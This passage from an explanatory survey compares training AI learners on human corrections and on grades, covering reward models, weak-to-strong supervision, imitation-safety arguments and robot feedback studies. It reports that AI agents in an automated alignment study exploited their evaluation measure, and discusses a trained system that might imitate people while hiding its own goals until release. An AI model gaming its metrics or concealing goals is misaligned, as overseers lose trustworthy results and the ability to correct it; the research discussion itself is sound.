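Code with tests is a weaker case. The tests show whether the program gives the right output for the inputs they cover, but other inputs may expose a security hole. Describing everything a program should do, precisely enough for a computer to check, can take as much work as writing the program.

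A patient can tell whether medical advice is clear and kind, but usually not whether it is right. A doctor who can judge it reliably could probably have given good advice too, so grading has less of an advantage over correcting. Waiting to see one patient's outcome doesn't help much. Suppose one treatment cures 70% of patients and another 60%. A developer would need to follow roughly 350 patients on each treatment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

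An overseer can compare a quotation in a long research report with its source in a minute, but finding out whether the report omits an important study means searching the literature, which is a large part of the work of writing it. In a similar example from Christiano, a learner can copy a picture after seeing only that one, but an overseer who wants to confirm that a picture is original has to consider every existing picture. One remedy he suggests is to let the overseer see how the learner produced its work. For a research report, that could mean showing the searches the learner ran and the papers it opened but left out.

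### Why a learned grader can help

Even if the overseer's judgements are good, it isn't obvious why a developer should use them to train a reward model. DPO trains the learner directly on the same preference labels, and a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data does. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the learner can represent the same set of reward functions, and training must also find the exact optimum.

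In practice, training a reward model first can give better results than training the learner directly on people's choices. Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise online posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. They trained one learner with DPO directly on these choices. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same choices, had the learner write 25 summaries of each post, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst. They then ran DPO on these new pairs, with all other settings unchanged. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second learner's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The reward model could also improve a learner already trained with DPO on the original choices, without any new human feedback.

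Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and neural networks can learn simpler rules from less data. They illustrate a related point with a maze, where a grader only has to recognise routes that reach the exit without going through a wall, whereas a learner has to know which way to turn at every junction. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that do well by that rule.

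Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the learner picked the best summary almost as well as one the learner's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Extra practice doesn't seem to be the cause, because the results barely improved when the learner wrote summaries for nearly three times as many posts.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear if judging was no easier than doing, and they tested this in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, which are about as simple to write as to judge. The reward model raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. Second, they scored each summary by how many of its words appeared, in order, in a reference summary written by a person. A grader using this standard needs to know the reference summary for every post, and could then simply copy it. The reward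 model did not improve the score, although another round of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, which shows that improvement was still possible.

The assistant's eight-digit reference code is like the second test. An overseer who can tell whether the code is right must be able to look it up, and so could just as easily provide the correct code.

Swamy and colleagues regard their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, not as proven. All their experiments involve summaries. Both routes start from preference labels, so the experiments don't compare grading with copying an overseer's own work. The advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the learner would have enough examples to learn the harder rule directly.

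### Does copying stop at the overseer's level?

A learner that copies one person perfectly will only be as good as that person, but by copying many people it can become better than any of them. Suppose that, for any given email, 60% of a firm's staff would write the right date and the rest would make various mistakes. An assistant that reproduces their behaviour will be right 60% of the time. If it always chooses the most probable date instead, it will be right every time. Choosing the most probable date only removes mistakes that people don't share. If 60% of the staff would take the wrong date from the old calendar entry, the assistant would be wrong every time.

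A model can also learn more from people's writing than the writers knew. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factorise each number, which is much harder. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. As commenters on the essay pointed out, this doesn't show that a real model will surpass people. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee better output. A model that can predict a person's spelling mistakes perfectly will make the same mistakes if it simply continues their text.

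Another way to raise the limit is to help the overseer. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a model that points out possible bugs in a large program. A person can confirm a bug much more easily than find one. Leike and colleagues proposed repeating this, with each generation of AI systems helping people judge the next.

An overseer can also give better demonstrations with help. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests that a learner could imitate a person working with an AI system instead of a person working alone. For example, a user who struggles with formal emails could choose a draft from an existing assistant and edit it, and the new assistant could then learn from the edited email.

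The person still has to understand enough to use the help. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes an AI system that is trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology and considers a plan in terms its supervisor has never heard of. The supervisor can't grade or correct the plan.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers study this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The strong model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts. This was surprising because training had only pushed the strong model to reproduce the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones.

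The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student with weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, a PGR of 0.5 means the student scored 70% after training on the teacher's labels.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much higher figure. Two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, they reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. A group of AI agents then spent another five days on the problem, or 800 hours of combined work, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, those PGRs would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

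The result is probably weaker evidence about weak supervision in general than 0.97 suggests. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, had access to a server that evaluated their methods. Measuring PGR requires correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have for a task that nobody can judge. The Decoder also reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic found that the agents had exploited the measure in unexpected ways, and its claim that automated research is already practical covers only problems whose outcomes can be graded.

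Researchers have proposed several reasons why a student can outperform its teacher. The student may be able to represent patterns that the teacher can't, training may discourage it from fitting every label exactly, or training may stop before it has learned all the teacher's mistakes. As with human graders, random mistakes probably do less harm than consistent ones, because a strong student can learn consistent mistakes perfectly.

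*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak teachers still tend to do worse than students trained on correct labels. The teacher's confident mistakes are especially harmful when the student meets unfamiliar kinds of examples. The paper's method uses a model's internal activity to predict which weak labels are correct, so that training can rely on those.

Other recent methods train the strong student without copying the weak model's answers. *Allspark* (2026) describes one called Direct-OPD, which compares a weak model before and after reinforcement learning. The student writes its own text and is rewarded according to how much the weak model's training raised the probability of that text. Suppose training raised the weak model's probability of checking a calendar entry's age from 0.1 to 0.4. The student then gets a reward of log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4, for checking the age. It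 learns from the weak model's improvement without having to adopt that model's other habits.

### Is the limit a safety benefit?

Some researchers see a reason to prefer copying if it keeps a learner close to what people do. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. An AI system that gained such control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating people very poorly, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

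Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, including one from David Krueger. He suggests that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler description of people's behaviour than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue the goal by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter reply that people's actions are easy to tell apart from perfect optimisation, so the simpler rule would fit the training data badly.

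Another objection is that training might produce a system with goals of its own, which imitates people until its developers release it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a system would need one part that predicts what people do and another that determines whether to imitate them. During training, the second part would always have to select imitation. It would do nothing useful, so further training should gradually remove it. They don't consider this argument conclusive, partly because it depends on how future models are built.

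In *Against mimicry*, Christiano objects that real machines can't copy people exactly. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks the blocks that slowly but does fail 5% of the time, so by many standard measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will never do anything its user wouldn't do.

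The safety argument also doesn't cover most current language models, because developers train them with reinforcement learning after imitation. The penalty for drifting from the original model may not preserve the benefit, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious imitator can't be certain what a person would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. If such an action gets a high reward, reinforcement learning can make it common despite the penalty, as in the example of the flattering draft.

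More training data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but new ones keep arising. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal imitator, the drift a developer can safely allow grows extremely slowly with the amount of data. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found that it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when unsure. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version to test.

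Steven Byrnes accepts that imitation makes AI systems safer but doubts that they can stay safe as they become more capable. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says imitation is why developers can so easily get honest and helpful behaviour from current models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that copying people can't take a system far beyond what people have already worked out. To go further, developers will need systems that search for whatever actions achieve a goal, and he expects those systems to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

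A commenter on the essay objected that people invented writing and science themselves, so a system that couldn't do the same would imitate them badly. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to entirely new subjects. The commenter also pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, which weakens Byrnes's claim that nearly all their abilities come from imitation. This growth also means that fewer of the most capable models are the pure imitators that Cohen and Hutter consider safe.

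## How should corrections and grades be combined?

Most developers start with demonstrations, then move on to preference labels or scores. A learner that can't yet do the task writes poor drafts, and a choice between two poor drafts gives it little information about what a good one looks like. Raghavendra and colleagues' budget study found that preference labels worked badly in maths without a few demonstrations first.

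### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

Demonstrations also help a learner choose better questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that a robot finds out at least as much about what a person wants if the demonstrations come before its comparison questions as it does in the opposite order. For a single question, the proof comes down to

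$$I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; q^* \mid D) \;\ge\; I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; \tilde q \mid D)$$

where ω stands for the person's values, D for the demonstrations, and I for the average information, in bits, that one thing gives about another. The answer q* is to a question the robot chose after seeing the demonstrations, and q̃ is to one it chose before. The right side is the total from asking first, because two pieces of evidence carry the same total in either order. The left side can't be smaller, because the robot picks q* to be as informative as possible given what it has already seen.

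Suppose the assistant can ask the user only once to choose between two drafts. If it asks before seeing any of the user's emails, it may offer a formal draft and a casual one, and learn a preference that the user's next email to a client would probably have shown anyway. If it sees that email first, it can ask about something the email left open, such as whether a correct date matters more than a formal greeting.

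The theorem has three main assumptions. People are more likely to give demonstrations that suit their values, following the same kind of formula as Jeon and colleagues use. The robot chooses each question to maximise the expected information, but it doesn't choose which demonstrations it gets, so they carry the same information whenever they arrive. If the robot could also choose which demonstration to request, the theorem wouldn't settle the order of demonstrations and questions.

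The proof also seems weaker for a series of questions, because the robot picks them one at a time and the best single question isn't always the best start to a series. In simulations, though, putting a demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better than adding it after the questions. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than its timing. The robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task.

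Bıyık and colleagues then had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People thought the combined system did the task better, and they preferred it for future use. But they didn't rate it as significantly easier (p = 0.297), even though many struggled to steer the arm. Several complained about the wait of roughly 45 seconds for each question, which adds up to about 11 minutes. The study supports combining the two signals, but it didn't test which should come first.

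### Choosing what to ask for next

The best question is one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give easily. Bıyık and colleagues express this as

$$\text{information} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the learner knew the person's values, which is high when the person can hardly tell the options apart. An older method left out the second term, so a choice between two identical drafts got the highest possible score.

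Questions also take time. Suppose the assistant thinks the user prefers one of four greetings for clients, each equally likely. It can show two drafts, one with "Dear Ms Okafor" and one with "Hey!", and the user takes 5 seconds to choose. A user who prefers neither picks one at random. Or the assistant can ask the user to type the greeting they want, which takes 10 seconds.

| Greetings still possible | Choose between two drafts | Type the greeting |
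|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.5 bits, or 0.1 per second | 2 bits, or 0.2 per second |
| Only "Dear Ms Okafor" and "Hey!" | 1 bit, or 0.2 per second | 1 bit, or 0.1 per second |

Typing takes the user twice as long as choosing between drafts, but it is the better use of time when four greetings are possible. When only two are left, choosing is better because it gives the same information as typing.

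Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost from the information instead of dividing by it, so the developer has to put both in the same units. If a second of the user's time is worth 0.15 bits, the choice between drafts has a net value of −0.25 in the first row and 0.25 in the second, while typing has 0.5 and −0.5. The ranking here is the same as with division, but subtraction also tells the learner to stop asking once every available question has a negative net value. They prove that this is the right time to stop, because later questions can't be worth more than the best one available now.

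Information about a preference is useless if the situation never comes up again. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner that deals with this by looking ahead at a whole list of tasks. COIL controls a robot that sorts objects alongside a person. For each object, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the person to demonstrate a new one, ask where the person wants the object, or leave the object to the person.

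They treat this as the problem companies face when deciding where to build warehouses. A warehouse costs money to open but can then serve many customers cheaply. Similarly, a demonstration takes a lot of effort but lets the robot handle similar objects later, whereas the person's help is good for only one object.

In one set of simulations, a demonstration took 100 units of effort, a question about preferences 20, a task done by the person 80, and a task done by the robot 10. For an object that appears once, teaching the robot takes 130 units and leaving the object to the person takes 80. If the object appears twice, teaching takes 140 and leaving it to the person takes 160. COIL therefore requested lessons about repeated objects and left one-off objects to the person. Its average total was 840 units, compared with 974 for a method that chose questions by information gain and ended up querying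 everything.

On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, COIL's average cost was 870, compared with 1,075 for a planner that asked about preferences whenever it was unsure. That planner asked 14 such questions per run, and COIL asked 1.5, because COIL didn't ask about objects it was going to leave to the person. These averages cover four runs each. In another run, the robot couldn't learn to pick up a shiny white mug. COIL asked for one lesson and then left the mugs to the person, while the other planner kept asking for lessons.

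COIL requires a list of upcoming tasks, but an email assistant can only roughly predict which clients the user will write to next month. Vats and colleagues also chose the figures for human effort themselves, whereas a developer would have to measure how long people take.

### Correcting and marking in the same session

A person watching a robot may know how to fix one mistake but not another. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) describes CEILing, a method designed for this situation. The robot starts with 10 demonstrations, then practises while a person watches. Its actions count as good by default. When it goes wrong, the person steers it with a controller if the movement is easy to fix. Otherwise, they press a button to mark its actions as bad until it recovers.

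The learner then trains to copy these actions, with a weight of 1 for the robot's own good actions, 0 for its bad ones, and a higher weight for corrections because they are rarer. Ten people with only five minutes of practice tested this and several simpler methods on four simulated tasks, such as unplugging a charger.

| Training | Average success | Range over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 10 demonstrations | 38% | 20–78% |
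| Good and bad marks, no corrections | 49% | 32–81% |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 74% | 71–76% |
| Copying 100 demonstrations | 75% | 56–88% |
| Corrections and all of the robot's own actions | 87% | 83–91% |
| Corrections and the robot's good actions (CEILing) | 94% | 92–96% |

Most of the improvement over grades alone came from corrections, but grades also made it possible to discard mistakes that people noticed but didn't fix, which corrections couldn't do. Discarding them raised the success rate from 87% to 94%. On a real robot, CEILing reached success rates of 83 to 95% on four tasks after at most about an hour of training.

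Copying the learner's own actions helped here, though it didn't in Lauffer and colleagues' coding experiment. This is probably because participants here stepped in when they saw a problem, so the learner's actions before that were mostly fine.

The comparison puts grading at a disadvantage, because a bad mark in this experiment only removed an action from the training data instead of giving it a negative weight. The marks-only learner could therefore become more consistent at what it already did, but nothing pushed it away from its mistakes.

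### Corrections for big mistakes, grades for the rest

Newer robots use much larger models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained one such model on demonstrations, corrections and grades together. After learning from demonstrations, the robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to fix a mistake.

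A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. If an action brings the robot closer to success than expected by more than a set threshold, the system labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The robot's model trains on all the actions, including the bad ones, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the system always sets the label to positive, so the robot imitates the better actions and not the bad ones.

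The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on most tasks, including making espresso and folding T-shirts. On espresso and a harder laundry task, it completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as a model trained mainly on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often.

Amin and colleagues use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to be enough, because taking over disrupts the task, even experts are inconsistent, and a person can't easily make a robot slightly faster by correcting it. Grades can make it faster because they reward quick success. On the T-shirt task, two rounds of practice without corrections raised the number of shirts folded per hour by 50%.

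The system labels every correction as positive, however clumsy it is. This is reasonable with expert operators but would be risky with people like those who struggled to steer the arm in Bıyık and colleagues' study. The box-assembly results combine both kinds of attempt, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) later separated the stages, training fleets of up to 96 robots on five tasks, such as packing a phone into its box. Copying demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and expert corrections raised it to 81.0%. People then only reset the scene and labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and the average rose to 97.3%. The overseers themselves succeeded about 81% of the time when they operated the robots by hand.

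The system used failures to choose what the robots practised. When an attempt failed, the system took about three seconds from just before the end and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The robots then trained more often on what had worked in those moments. With 16 robots on the phone-packing task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. Copying successful attempts chosen at random lowered it to 64.2%.

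The results don't show that grades are better than corrections, because the grading stage came last, started from the corrected policy and added more data. Each signal also had limits. Adding robots to the correction stage eventually stopped helping on two tasks and hurt performance on a third, possibly because people couldn't watch so many at once. The grading stage sometimes made the policy worse when it used only eight robots, perhaps because they produced too few successes.

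The same experiment included a version of Amin and colleagues' method, which kept using human corrections. Its score on phone packing fell to 75.0% after training, although its average over the five tasks was about 86%. This version had only one round of training and a different underlying model, so the result is weak evidence against the original method.

### Grade a strong model, then teach a small one

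With language models, a developer can use grades to train one model and corrections to train another. Suppose the developer wants a small, cheap model and has only a few thousand maths problems with reliable answers. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using those problems first to train a larger model with reinforcement learning, rather than using them directly on the small one. The paper calls this a sparse-to-dense principle, since the larger model gets one grade per answer and the smaller one gets guidance on every token. The method has four stages.

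1. The larger model trains with reinforcement learning on the problems and becomes the teacher.
2. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers the teacher wrote.
3. The student trains by on-policy distillation from the same teacher.
4. If the developer has kept some problems back, the student trains on them with reinforcement learning.

The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student without the last stage. The teachers have 8 billion parameters.

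| How the student was trained | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| The same, with about four times the compute | 76.1% | 20.1% |
| Taught by the larger model as it was | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Taught by a larger model fine-tuned on a 120B model's answers | 76.9% | 22.1% |
| Taught by a larger model after reinforcement learning | 79.3% | 25.2% |

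Grades probably work better on the larger model because it solves more of the problems, so there are more successes to reinforce. Both teaching stages mattered. The student scored 77.6% on MATH-500 without the second stage and 76.0% without the third. The second stage helps by moving the student closer to its teacher before the ratings begin.

A bigger but untrained teacher left the student worse off than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The same happened with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher and on code. With a trained teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 62.1% on MATH-500, compared with 59.8% from direct reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a Qwen student scored 91.2% compared with 87.9%.

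But the teacher doesn't have to get its skill from grades. The teacher fine-tuned on another model's answers also produced a slightly better student than direct reinforcement learning. A developer who already has access to an excellent teacher may therefore gain less from the first stage. The two stages together took about four times as much compute as training the student directly, so this approach makes most sense when checked problems are scarcer than computing power.

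The student could still learn from grades afterwards. When Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the first three stages, the student scored 75.4%. Reinforcement learning on the other half raised this to 78.5%, while the same amount of training on the first half gave 75.7%. Using all the problems for the teacher still did slightly better, at 79.3%.

### When the signals disagree

These combinations work when the corrections and the grades encourage the same behaviour. Suppose users edit the assistant's emails to add formal greetings, and after learning to copy the edits, it includes one in 90% of emails. The developer then trains it with a score that rewards short emails, and leaving out the greeting earns 1 extra point. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, the share with a formal greeting falls to 55%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, it falls to 14%, so the second stage undoes most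 of what the users taught even though both signals worked as intended.

Mixing the two signals in one stage wouldn't resolve this conflict. The result would be a compromise that depends on the weights, and the assistant might greet some clients and not others for no reason a user could see. The developer has to decide which signal should control the greeting. Here, the developer can simply leave the greeting out of the word count used for the score.

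A user's feedback sometimes seems contradictory. The user might give a thumbs up to an email that opens with "Hey!" on Monday, then change "Hey!" to "Dear" in another email on Thursday. More examples help when the learner has never seen a situation, but not when the examples contradict each other. If Monday's email went to a friend and Thursday's to a client, the learner needs information about the recipient. If both went to the same client, it should ask the user.

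A second signal can also hurt because it is poor, even if it has the same aim as the first. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, the learner did worse with three demonstrations than with one, because good demonstrations of that task were hard to produce and the extra ones made the learner too confident in the wrong goal. Misra and colleagues' combined loss on partly edited emails added little or nothing, as did the randomly chosen hints in *OpenClaw-RL*.

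A developer can look for conflicts between corrections and grades before training. Each user edit gives a draft and a version the user liked better, so the developer can score both with the grader. If the original draft scores higher in 40% of cases, either the grader is unreliable or it measures something the users don't want. Reading a few dozen of those pairs should show which.
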